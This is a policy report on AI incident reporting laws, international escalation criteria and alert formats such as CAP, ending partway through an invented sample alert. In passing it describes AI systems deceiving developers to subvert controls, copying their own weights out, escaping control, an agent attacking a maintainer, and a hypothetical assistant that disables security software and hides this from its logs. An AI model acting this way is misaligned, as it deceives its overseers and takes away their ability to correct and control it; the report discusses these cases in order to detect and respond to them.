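SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It sets two deadlines and a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). Developers and the public can file confidential reports through a web portal, according to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office also handles the state's other emergencies, so it would be well placed to turn an urgent report into a public warning, but SB 53 sets no rule for when it should.

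The law calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.

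A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fourth kind of critical safety incident requires no harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* describes it as a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

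A company that catches thieves copying its model's weights therefore has no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until somebody gets hurt, and it may never find out if somebody does. The law handles this event worst, although it is probably the one for which an early alert would be most useful.

SB 53 also requires some confidence about the cause. The text on ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes from catastrophic risk any harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. That test is sensible for a court but hard to apply in the first few hours of an incident.

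New York's law has a shorter standard deadline, but it is still too long for an alert. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents. *Designing escalation criteria*, written in April 2026, gives August 2026 as the start date. But the European Commission had already proposed in late 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so the duty could apply to few systems at first.

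General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, and the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how their developers can comply. Developers who sign the code have five days to report cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out, even if no one has been injured. They can also report harm without proving that the model caused it, if a link is reasonably likely.

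In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Two regulators with the same facts would therefore have disagreed about whether there was anything to report, and a shared message format would not have settled the disagreement.

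GovAI wants lawmakers to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both changes would cover events that someone could still act on. Most of its other recommendations, such as independent investigations and rules on preserving data, would improve the later report instead. One exception is a pilot of safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly.

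### What goes into a report

A report under California's SB 53 must give only four items, which would all fit in an alert: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the model involved, the harm and who suffered it, the evidence of the model's role, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. Developers are unlikely to know the root cause within two days, but they can add to their first report later.

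Two templates without legal force cover similar information. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, on the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and its task. *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances.

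The rules and proposals often call for what happened, when, how bad it was, who was harmed and which system was involved, but few call for advice to the recipient. The clearest exception is the EU code, under which developers report what they recommend the authorities do. Readers in START's experiments needed instructions most, so an agency that built its AI alerts by shortening one of these report forms would probably leave out the most useful part.

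These lists are good evidence of what regulators and researchers want to know, but there is still little public evidence that a company can supply it by the deadline. California's emergency office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but according to the copy of the law on CounselStack, it can't include anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summaries may therefore contain little about the most important incidents.

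### Eight criteria for going international

None of these laws specifies when one government should warn another. *Designing escalation criteria* proposes eight criteria for this, in a fixed order. The three possible outcomes are escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, in the paper's narrower sense, which offers information or help without a full mobilisation; and no international action.

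| Criterion | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Continue | No action |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | No action |
| 3. Does an immediate trigger apply? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the group together | Assess it alone |
| 5. Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Continue |
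| 6. Does containing the incident, or dealing with its spread, require international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8. Did a serious near miss reveal a weakness that others may share? | Alert | No action |

The order matters most at the third step, which checks for three immediate triggers: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights, where nobody has confirmed containment; and a developer's loss of the ability to correct or shut down its system. Because this step comes before the severity check, the theft of a model can lead to escalation before the model hurts anyone. The argument for acting early is that the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and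 no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage.

For the first criterion, assessors judge whether AI was involved and rate their confidence in that judgment as high, medium or low. If they think AI was involved but with low confidence, the incident stays in the process while they gather more evidence. If they think it was not involved, they drop the incident only when their confidence is at least medium.

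The fourth criterion groups incidents that share a root cause and happen close together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, 60 days for a similar setting or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. A single developer can reliably check only the first, because the others require data from several companies.

The framework measures irreversible harm by D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). Assessors estimate D separately for four stages of recovery: stopping the process that causes harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring society. For example, a company might stop a rogue agent from doing further damage (D close to 0 at the first stage) but never regain control of it (D = 1 at the second).

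Since nobody will know D at the start, assessors begin with the worst value that fits the first reports and revise it later. This follows an argument from environmental economics that keeping options open has a value of its own when an outcome is both uncertain and irreversible. Starting too high is therefore better than dismissing the incident and losing the chance to act, although it causes more false alarms.

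### The test on ten incidents

The same team walked ten documented incidents through the criteria.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok generated sexualised images of real people without their consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence | Escalate |
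| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign in several countries | Escalate |
| A linked network published propaganda for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role | No action |
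| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | No action |
| OpenAI did not warn police about a violent user before a school shooting in Canada | No action |

The team also changed some details to see what would change the result. If AI had helped the alleged ricin plotters make the poison, the case would have been escalated at once under the third criterion. If thieves had used the exposed platform's access tokens to move money, the alert would have become an escalation.

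The framework worked best for single, severe events in which AI's role was clear, and less well for harm that builds up over time. For example, OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress. Because the product is global and the harm continues, the criterion for cross-border spread would always be met. A constant alarm would be useless, so the paper recommends escalating only when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks do with fraud losses.

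The severity scale also worked poorly for psychological harm. It measures things such as deaths and financial losses, and has no adjustment for child victims. Even *Designing escalation criteria*, which introduced the framework, seems to apply it inconsistently. One part says the severity check caught the deepfake incident, while another says the images reached only level 3 and the incident escalated because it spread across borders. A duty officer with an hour to decide would probably also find the framework hard to apply consistently.

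The second criterion excludes no domains, yet in the test the team dismissed the Israeli targeting systems because they were military. It did so even though it estimated the severity at 5, the highest in the set. Either the criterion or the test result needs to change. Until then, two countries could follow the same paper and reach opposite decisions.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado draw three lessons for existing laws. Rules that require confirmed harm will catch stolen model weights and weapons threats too late. Rules that cover only single incidents will miss harm that shows up only as a pattern. Legal definitions can also be impossible to apply under pressure. For example, an engineer can check whether a file has left the company's systems, but not whether a chatbot has breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental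 rights".

The test is useful for finding gaps like these, but it is much weaker evidence that the criteria would work in an emergency, because the designers chose the incidents themselves and used facts that often emerged only afterwards. The natural next step is the exercise they recommend with officials and developers. It would be more informative if participants saw only what people knew in the first hour.

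### Reporting, sharing and response

Slides from a US government workshop on 14 May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate three activities that people often run together. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
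| Timing | Continuous | After the incident, within a set period | In real time |
| Direction | Between many parties | Usually from industry to an authority | Between many parties |

Most of the rules above are a poor guide to what an alert should say, largely because they belong in the middle column and an alert belongs mainly in the last.

The slides also warn against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The first warning seems right for a full report but wrong for an alert, which should go out before the analysis is complete. Regulators could avoid the conflict by asking for a few facts immediately and the analysis later. They would also need to make sure that sharing information does not accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, which is the slides' third warning. If a quick alert set off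 a legal deadline, company lawyers would want to review it first, which would delay it.

Industry's main proposal is closer to information sharing. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, analyse them and turn the lessons into advice. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August. According to its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other organisations wrote the draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance, the group behind SAFE, has about 120 member organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

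SAFE does resemble an alert in one respect, because it would promptly notify the organisations an incident affects. It could also publish machine-readable detection rules and policies, which might be more useful than a written warning to a company whose software could act on them immediately. But SAFE is still a draft, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments. There is no record yet of how quickly it would notify anyone, or whether companies would confide in a body that includes their competitors.

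### Calls for emergency arrangements

Other proposals start by defining levels of emergency rather than what a report must contain. *Designing escalation criteria* describes three levels distinguished by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. An AI incident is limited, contained and recoverable. An AI emergency moves faster and needs immediate national or even international intervention. An AI crisis causes harm on a large scale, often across borders or sectors. A single danger level like this is easy to announce, but it doesn't show whether the problem is speed, size or spread.

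Global Business Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* calls on governments to agree on triggers and a severity scale in advance, name a global coordinator, appoint national contact points that work around the clock, and share essential information within minutes. It also recommends backup channels such as radio and a central role for the United Nations.

Its most important request is for rules on acting when AI involvement is credible but unconfirmed. The early signs might look like an ordinary outage or data breach, and proof could take weeks. The EU code and the escalation criteria also allow for a suspected cause, so there is reasonable agreement that issuers should be able to label a cause "suspected" in an alert. There is much less agreement on how recipients should respond to such an alert. Hospitals could restore a backup whatever caused an outage, but disconnecting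 an AI system that turned out not to be the cause might make matters worse.

Global Business Outlook also suggests registering trusted senders and approving alert templates in advance. This is very close to proposing CAP, though the article does not name it. These would be among the easiest items on the list, because governments already have a register of alerting authorities and a format that can hold a template. The article does not say where to set the triggers or who would have the authority to declare an emergency, and agreeing on those points would be much harder.

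### Is the format the bottleneck?

People who would run such a system could reasonably object that noticing an incident, being willing to report it and having the authority to act are all harder than writing the message.

Good evidence supports each part of this objection. On detection, *Designing escalation criteria* found that three of the four incidents in the Russian influence campaign left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors made the connection. On willingness, Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many independent researchers do not report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. And according to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents with AI agents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, not through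 the reporting rules.

The Canadian school shooting is the clearest example of a failure of judgement. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not contact the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. A better alert form would have changed nothing, since the company knew whom to call and could have explained the case in plain English.

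AI companies seem to be getting a little more willing to disclose incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents along with a framework for reporting misalignment, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. But a company that discloses voluntarily can choose when to do it.

Format and willingness are not entirely separate, however. Longpre and Appel say researchers also stay silent because they have no good way to distribute what they find. Some tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre and Appel's proposals include a standard flaw report and a coordination centre to pass it to everyone concerned. The centre could not do this quickly if each report arrived in a different form.

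Common fields would also help with detection, at least when the evidence is spread across companies, because nobody can tell that five developers have seen the same failure if each describes it differently. *Designing escalation criteria* lists shared definitions, compatible data formats and data-sharing agreements among the requirements for spotting such patterns. A form that accepts "unknown" might also encourage people to send a warning earlier, although nobody seems to have tested this with AI developers.

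The objection is strongest for a company's first call to its government, and the reply is strongest for alerts between governments. Even between governments, it would be better to agree first on who may send an alert and what should trigger it. Adopting a format takes less work and is easier to announce, so governments may do that first and wrongly believe they are prepared.

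## What other fields did: adapting CAP or building their own format

Emergency managers in the United States, Canada and Australia adapted CAP to their own warning systems. Cybersecurity teams, nuclear regulators and health ministries mostly built their own formats. An AI agency would face the same choice, but it could do both, since several of these fields use CAP to warn the public and another format to inform specialists.

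### National profiles

Every message that follows a national profile must also pass standard CAP validation, so software that doesn't support the profile can still read the message.

One message in the American profile had to work for broadcasters, weather radio and mobile phones. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol, v. 1.2 USA Integrated Public Alert and Warning System* (2009) requires an event code, an expiry time and at least one area, all of which are optional in CAP itself. Messages for those three channels also need a three-letter code from the older broadcast system. Receivers ignore any start time and treat the alert as effective immediately. The profile only recommends a description and an instruction, even though readers in START's experiments needed them most.

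Every info block under this profile must be suitable for immediate public release, so an agency could not use the profile for a confidential warning about stolen model weights. It would have to send that warning as plain CAP over a separate channel. Adding an event code for AI looks easier, because broadcasting equipment that follows the profile must pass on any three-letter code, even one missing from the FCC's list, and so would not need replacing. The FCC would still have to decide when stations should air alerts with the new code.

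FEMA set out its requirements in December 2008, a committee had a first draft in January 2009, and OASIS approved the profile on 13 October, before CAP 1.2 itself became a standard. The work took only about ten months, probably because the committee was mostly reconciling existing systems. The committee also dropped some of FEMA's requests, such as separate info blocks for each delivery system.

Canada took far longer to finish its profile. The version posted in May 2009 was still a beta, according to OASIS's *CAP Event Location Layer*, a message to the standards committee. A public review of version 1.0 ended in February 2016, and Public Safety Canada's *Canadian Profile of the Common Alerting Protocol CAP-CP* describes revisions that officials had not yet approved. Public Safety Canada's *Introduction and Rule Set 1.0* still gives the approval date as "TBD". But Canada had been using the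 beta versions since at least 2010, so the lack of approval did little harm.

The Canadian rules require each message to concern one event, use a code from a national list, state its language and identify a location. The language rule matters because Canada has two official languages. Without the one-event rule, a message could cover both a thunderstorm and a tornado, and an update about the storm would look like an update about the tornado too.

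Two features of the Canadian profile would suit AI alerts well. First, it keeps the rules, event codes and location codes in separate documents, so a committee can revise the event codes without changing the rules. This would help because a list of AI incident types would probably need frequent revision. Second, the profile allows "layers", extra fields that one organisation adds for its own users. For example, Canada's environment ministry can use a layer to show that people across southern Ontario should hear about a threat to Toronto. An AI agency could publish a layer for model names and versions and include it in a normal national alert.

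### Australia's profile

Australian officials began promoting CAP in 2006, and in April 2008 the country's fire and emergency agencies agreed to adopt it. After bushfires in the state of Victoria in February 2009, the government commissioned a study, which concluded that CAP was the most suitable format available (Australian Government, 2013). OASIS published the national profile as a specification on 26 April 2012, four years after the agencies' agreement (OASIS, *Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) Australia (AU) Profile V1.0 published as a Committee Specification*).

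The Australian Government wanted to avoid building a separate software connection for every warning technology, and some agencies were already using earlier versions of CAP in different ways. The standard requires that the profile not become a new format, a sensible precaution when each agency has its own reasons for wanting an exception.

Australia already had three levels of bushfire alert. OASIS's *Emergency Data Exchange Language (EDXL) Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) v1.2 Australia (AU)* (2013) suggests how to translate them into CAP's ratings.

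| Bushfire alert | Urgency | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Expected | Moderate |
| Watch and Act | Expected | Severe |
| Emergency Warning | Immediate | Extreme |

A translation like this should make different officers' ratings more consistent. But it uses only three of the 25 possible combinations of urgency and severity, and severity never rises without the alert level rising too. An AI agency that translated a single danger level into CAP would lose the main advantage of separate ratings. There is no suggested translation for certainty, so the officer still has to judge that case by case.

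The Australian profile also improves on CAP's free-text restriction field by requiring senders who use it to take their wording from the government's list of security markings, such as "CONFIDENTIAL", which software can recognise. This works well within one government, but two governments would need a list that both understood.

The Australian Government's *Australian All-Hazards Event Code List* (2012) has 176 entries, including cyber crime, internet service, product safety and a weather warning for sheep graziers, but none for AI. An AI alert could go out under "other urgent alerts" until someone added a code. The list names an authority for each category, but it is not obvious which one would be responsible for AI incidents. They could fall under security events, which belong to a committee of deputy police commissioners, or internet failures, which belong to the Attorney-General's Department.

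In one example in the profile, police in Western Australia phone the fire and emergency department, and its duty officer writes a CAP message on their behalf, naming the police as the source. An AI company could similarly raise the alarm by phoning an agency, without having to learn CAP.

### From devices to emergency services

The closest technical precedent for an alert from a company to a government is RFC 8876, an internet standard for automated emergency calls with no human voice. The standard, *Non-interactive Emergency Calls* (Rosen, Schulzrinne et al., 2020), describes how a sensor or medical monitor can send a CAP message either to an emergency call centre or to an intermediary, such as a security firm, that decides what to do next.

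This use of CAP has little to do with public warning. The sender is a private device, the scope can be Private, and the standard recommends leaving out the area block because the location is sent in another part of the call. The sample message reports a burglary with urgency Expected, severity Moderate and certainty Likely, and includes two sensor readings as parameters. The American phone gateway would block an alert with these ratings, but they may be adequate for a guard deciding whether to visit a building.

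An AI company's monitoring software could send a similar message when it detects, say, a model copying its own weights. Rosen and colleagues point out that a sensor may be malfunctioning, so a separate service, perhaps under human supervision, may need to filter its alerts and compare them with others before calling the emergency services. The case for such an intermediary would be strong for AI, because AI monitors produce false alarms too, and a service that received alerts from several companies could detect when they were all reporting the same problem.

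Automatic alerts would also bring new risks. The standard has no mechanism to limit how many messages reach a call centre's human staff. None of its security measures would stop a compromised sensor from sending convincing false alerts. If the AI model under suspicion could reach the monitoring software, it might be able to suppress an alert or send hundreds of false ones. The standard also provides no way to call the device back, so an AI company should include the phone number of someone on duty in its alerts.

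The sample message makes a small mistake by putting certainty before severity. CAP fixes the order of its fields, as Public Safety Canada notes, and severity comes first. Strict checking software would probably reject the message. Specialists made this mistake in a published standard, so a company should test its own messages before it needs them.

RFC 8876 shows that CAP can work between a private sender and an official receiver. It does not show that many devices use CAP this way or explain why its designers chose CAP over other formats.

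### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has its own alternatives to CAP, with separate formats for separate jobs. OASIS, which maintains CAP, also publishes two of the best known.

Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) describes attackers and their methods. Security companies and government agencies use it to exchange files that link, for instance, a piece of malware to the group that uses it and to a pattern for detecting it on a network. A STIX object can have a confidence score from 0 to 100, a much finer scale than CAP's certainty rating, but the score measures confidence in the information, not the probability of an event. STIX has no common field for how soon the recipient should act.

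The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a format for telling customers about a flaw in a product. An advisory lists the affected versions and the available remedies, and can also mark versions as not affected, fixed or under investigation. It usually rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. A customer's software can compare the advisory with a list of what the customer has installed.

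CSAF can therefore target users by product and version, which CAP cannot. For a flaw in a widely used AI model, a similar advisory would reach the right engineers and alert fewer people unnecessarily than a public alert would. In the first hour, the issuer could honestly give the status as "under investigation".

Another separate standard, the Traffic Light Protocol, covers sharing limits. It is a set of five labels that can go on any document, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains it.

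| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Governments could agree to write these labels in CAP's restriction field. This would give them a shared vocabulary, which Australia's national markings cannot provide. Like CAP's scopes, the labels do not encrypt anything.

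A newer format overlaps with CAP much more. *The Incident Detection Message Exchange Format version 2 (IDMEFv2)* (Lehmann, 2026) proposes a single format for cyberattacks, break-ins, equipment failures and natural hazards such as wildfires and earthquakes. Sensors and analysis software send alerts to a central console, where an operator decides whether an event is an incident and passes difficult cases to an analyst. The aim is to detect combined attacks, such as someone disabling a camera over the network and then walking through the door.

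The first version of the format covered only intrusions into computer systems. Eight European research projects have used the second version, which is still a draft, in fields that include energy, transport and space systems.

IDMEFv2 fits an earlier stage than a CAP alert. Its definition of an incident includes an event with a significant probability of compromising security, so it can be used to report an unconfirmed suspicion. Lehmann expects a fuller description to follow in other formats once an analyst understands the incident. An AI company could sensibly use a similar format inside its monitoring centre and keep CAP for warning outsiders.

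### Nuclear accidents

Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A country must immediately notify its neighbours and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of any accident whose radioactive release could affect those neighbours. The message must give the accident's nature, time and exact location. The country then sends further information as it becomes available, including the suspected cause, the weather and any protective measures taken or planned.

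Official contact points now post notifications on a secure IAEA website. The agency developed the International Radiological Information Exchange (IRIX), an XML format like CAP, for the data. IRIX has fields for radiation measurements, details of the release and forecasts of where it will travel. A neighbouring country's experts can put these directly into their own models. CAP could attach the same figures as a file, but it has no standard fields that would let software interpret them.

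The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has a different purpose, which is to help the public understand how serious an event is. It runs from 0 to 7, with each level meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4 on 12 March, raised it to 5 on 18 March and reached 7 only on 12 April. But by the evening of 12 March, the government had already ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave.

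The evacuation would have come a month late if it had depended on the final INES rating. The IAEA does not intend the scale to trigger emergency action. An AI severity scale would have the same limitation, because it takes time to learn how much harm a model has done. It could be very useful for explaining an incident afterwards, but a duty officer needs to know how soon to act and how sure the sender is. CAP rates both of these, unlike INES.

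Nuclear accidents are also easier to detect than AI incidents. Inspectors know where the reactors are, and radiation crossing a border will set off detectors in other countries even if the government responsible says nothing. Swedish monitors picked up the Chernobyl release before the Soviet Union announced it. Nobody has an equivalent detector for a stolen AI model, so an AI convention would depend more on the country concerned being willing to report an incident.

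### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations contain a decision procedure in Annex 2 that tells a country when to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A few diseases, such as smallpox and a new subtype of human influenza, always require notification. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
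- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough for notification, so 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers lead to it. The American phone filter is stricter, since an alert must pass on all three ratings. The difference is reasonable because an unnecessary message to WHO takes up an hour of some specialists' time, while an unnecessary phone alert can wake people across a city.

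Annex 2 also lets officials notify WHO without estimating an overall probability for the event. An unusual outbreak with a serious impact qualifies even if nobody knows whether it will spread. The immediate triggers in the proposed AI escalation criteria are based on much the same reasoning. For AI, a rule like this might be more valuable than a format, because it determines whether to send an alert at all, and a CAP message assumes that decision has already been made.

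The procedure is slow by the standards of public warning. Countries should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, so notification can take up to three days. Officials can also disagree about what counts as "serious" or "significant". And when they answer the fourth question, they are reminded that reporting the event may reduce their country's trade, which is a reason not to report it. A government with a leading AI company might feel similar pressure.

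### A compact packet with CAP's ratings

The most direct recent challenge to CAP is a proposal for emergency alerts on weak devices and failing networks. Koga (2026), in *Wire-format Alerting for Risk Notification*, criticizes CAP because its messages have no maximum size, grow with every added language, require complicated software to read and need not be signed. The proposed replacement, WARN, fits a basic alert into 132 bytes, almost half of which is a digital signature. Devices would relay alerts to each other, so an alert could spread even if part of the network failed.

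Koga keeps CAP's urgency, severity and certainty fields, with the same values, and gives each a single byte. Koga also keeps CAP's response codes and categories. Koga thought CAP badly designed in most other respects, so the choice to keep these fields is evidence in their favour. It is only mild evidence, because WARN also has to be easy to convert from CAP, and dropping the ratings would have made that harder.

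To guard against forgeries, a WARN receiver must reject any alert whose signature it cannot verify, whereas a CAP receiver should process it anyway. The drawback is that WARN relies on a single master key to control the list of trusted senders. If an attacker obtained it, every device might need a software update. Koga also advises countries to keep their networks separate so that a neighbour cannot flood them with false alerts, which would make WARN awkward for alerts between governments.

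It would suit AI incidents worse than CAP does. Every alert has a central point and a radius, and the largest radius that fits in the packet is about 655 kilometres, so an alert about a chatbot with users worldwide would have to leave the radius unknown. There is also no field for a written instruction, so the recipient would get a code such as "Avoid" and have to find the explanation through a second system, which the draft does not specify. "Shelter" may be enough for an earthquake, but "Avoid" is of little use to someone who does not know which software to avoid.

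WARN is one person's draft, and no warning agency appears to have adopted it. It expired on 11 November 2026, and a search in December found no later version. The ITU already publishes a compact binary version of CAP, which addresses part of the draft's criticism about size.

### Does the audience explain the choice?

| Case | Sender and receiver | Main contents | Rating of severity | Use of CAP |
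|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Canadian and Australian profiles | Authorities to the public | Event, place, advice | CAP's ratings | Adapted it |
| RFC 8876 | Devices to emergency services or an intermediary | Event, sensor data | CAP's ratings | Adapted it |
| STIX | Between security teams | Attackers, malware, signs of attack | No common scale | Separate format |
| CSAF | Software makers to customers | Affected versions, remedies | Usually 0 to 10 | Separate format |
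| IDMEFv2 | Sensors to a monitoring centre | Suspected incidents of any kind | Version 1 used info, low, medium and high | Separate format |
| IAEA notification and IRIX | Governments to the IAEA and one another | Release, measurements, protective measures | INES, from 0 to 7, for public explanation | Separate format |
| Annex 2 | Governments to WHO | Answers to four questions | Serious or not | A decision rule, which needs no particular format |
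| WARN | Authorities to devices | Codes, place, signature | CAP's ratings in one byte each | Separate format that borrows its fields |

Fields may use CAP when the public must act based on their location, and build their own format when specialists need to exchange technical detail. This explanation fits the national profiles, STIX, CSAF and IRIX well, and IDMEFv2 fairly well.

RFC 8876 is an awkward exception because it uses CAP for private messages to professionals, not for public alerts. Place still matters there, since the call has to reach the right emergency service. WARN is the opposite exception. It is meant for people who must act based on where they are, but its designer rejected CAP because of weak hardware and missing signatures. WARN is only one unadopted draft, though, so it should carry little weight.

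The explanation fits individual messages better than whole fields. A nuclear accident can produce both an IRIX file for foreign experts and a CAP alert for residents who need to stay indoors. Australia's event list has codes for radiological hazards, communicable diseases and cyber crime, although those fields also have their own specialist arrangements. Whether AI as a whole should use CAP may therefore be the wrong question, since a company's technical report and a government's public warning about the same incident could easily use different formats.

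History also explains some of the pattern. The nuclear convention is 18 years older than the first CAP standard, so its drafters could not have chosen CAP. STIX and CSAF's predecessor both began outside OASIS and moved there later, so sharing a publisher with CAP does not mean anyone compared them with it. Lehmann discusses how IDMEFv2 relates to seven other formats or groups of formats but does not include CAP, even though IDMEFv2 and CAP both cover wildfires and earthquakes. Some designers may have had good reasons to avoid CAP, and others may never have considered it.

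Only two of these cases include a written comparison explaining the choice. The Australian study picked CAP as the most suitable format, and Koga rejected it. Neither gave the difference between public and specialist audiences as the reason. For the other cases, the explanation is a guess based on what the formats contain.

The cases are also too few and too closely connected to test it properly. The Australian standard credits the Canadian profile group for some of its content, and the three national profiles adapt CAP for much the same job, so they are closer to one case than three. The fields covered here also all have well-documented formats. If people in another field tried CAP and dropped it without announcing it, they would have left much less to find, and a few such failures could change the conclusion.

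I would therefore treat the explanation as a reasonable starting point, not a rule. The evidence on feasibility is stronger. A country can write a profile in under a year if the systems behind it exist, although four years or more is also normal, and a private sender can use CAP to reach an official sender. CAP alerts can also include files, so an AI agency could attach a CSAF advisory or a STIX file. Officials would read the ratings and the instruction, and engineers would open the attachment.

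## Trial messages: three AI incidents written in CAP

CAP has suitable fields for most of what an AI alert should contain. The main gaps are in describing AI's part in the event and the harm that may follow. A sender could put most of that information in parameters, CAP's open slots for extra data.

| What the alert needs to give | Where it goes in CAP | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sender, time sent and a contact | sender, sent, sender name, contact | Direct |
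| What happened and what to do | event, description, instruction | Direct |
| Whether the event happened | certainty | Direct |
| Who may read the alert | scope, addresses, a handling code | Direct |
| Links to other agencies' records of the incident | incidents | Direct |
| Type of AI incident | event code | Through a new code list |
| Model and version | parameter | Through a parameter |
| Confidence that AI was the cause | parameter | Through a parameter |
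| Chance of harm, if none has happened yet | parameter | Through a parameter |
| Harm to privacy, rights or mental health | parameter | Through a parameter |
| Whether anyone has contained the problem | parameter | Through a parameter |
| A deadline more than an hour away | parameter | Through a parameter |
| Automatic delivery to users of one product | Free-text audience only | None |
| Secret details for some recipients of a message | None | None |
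| Harm with no clear beginning or end | None | None |

These contents come mainly from the AI reporting rules, the proposed escalation criteria and the research on warnings. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) considers 27 facts that might help decide whether to escalate an incident and rejects nine. One is the attacker's intent, which an alert can also leave out because officials rarely know it at first. Another is the affected sector, but an alert should include it because hospitals need to know when a warning is meant for them.

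The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. In OASIS's list of event terms, an event has a beginning and an end. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing harms that have neither, such as chatbots worsening some users' mental health. An agency could limit alerts to abnormal rises in the rate of harm, but it would need to know the normal rate, and AI companies have so far published figures occasionally rather than continuously.

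### Three invented incidents

The following incidents are all invented:

- **Message (a):** An AI company suspects that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model. Its government privately alerts two others.
- **Message (b):** A cyberattack, apparently run by an AI agent, disrupts hospitals in three countries. Each country warns its own public.
- **Message (c):** Testers discover that a widely used AI office assistant sometimes switches off security software on the computers it manages and leaves this out of its logs. Nobody is known to have suffered harm.

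Writing messages about these incidents can show only that CAP has room for the facts, not that a company would report them, that an official would send the alert, or that anyone would trust it and act. The ratings are also judgement calls. Different assessors might have reached different conclusions, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge about their own test.

### Message (a): a suspected theft

```xml
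<alert xmlns="urn:oasis:names:tc:emergency:cap:1.2">
  <identifier>A-20270309-01</identifier>
  <sender>duty@agency-a.example</sender>
  <sent>2027-03-09T14:20:00-00:00</sent>
  <status>Exercise</status>
  <msgType>Alert</msgType>
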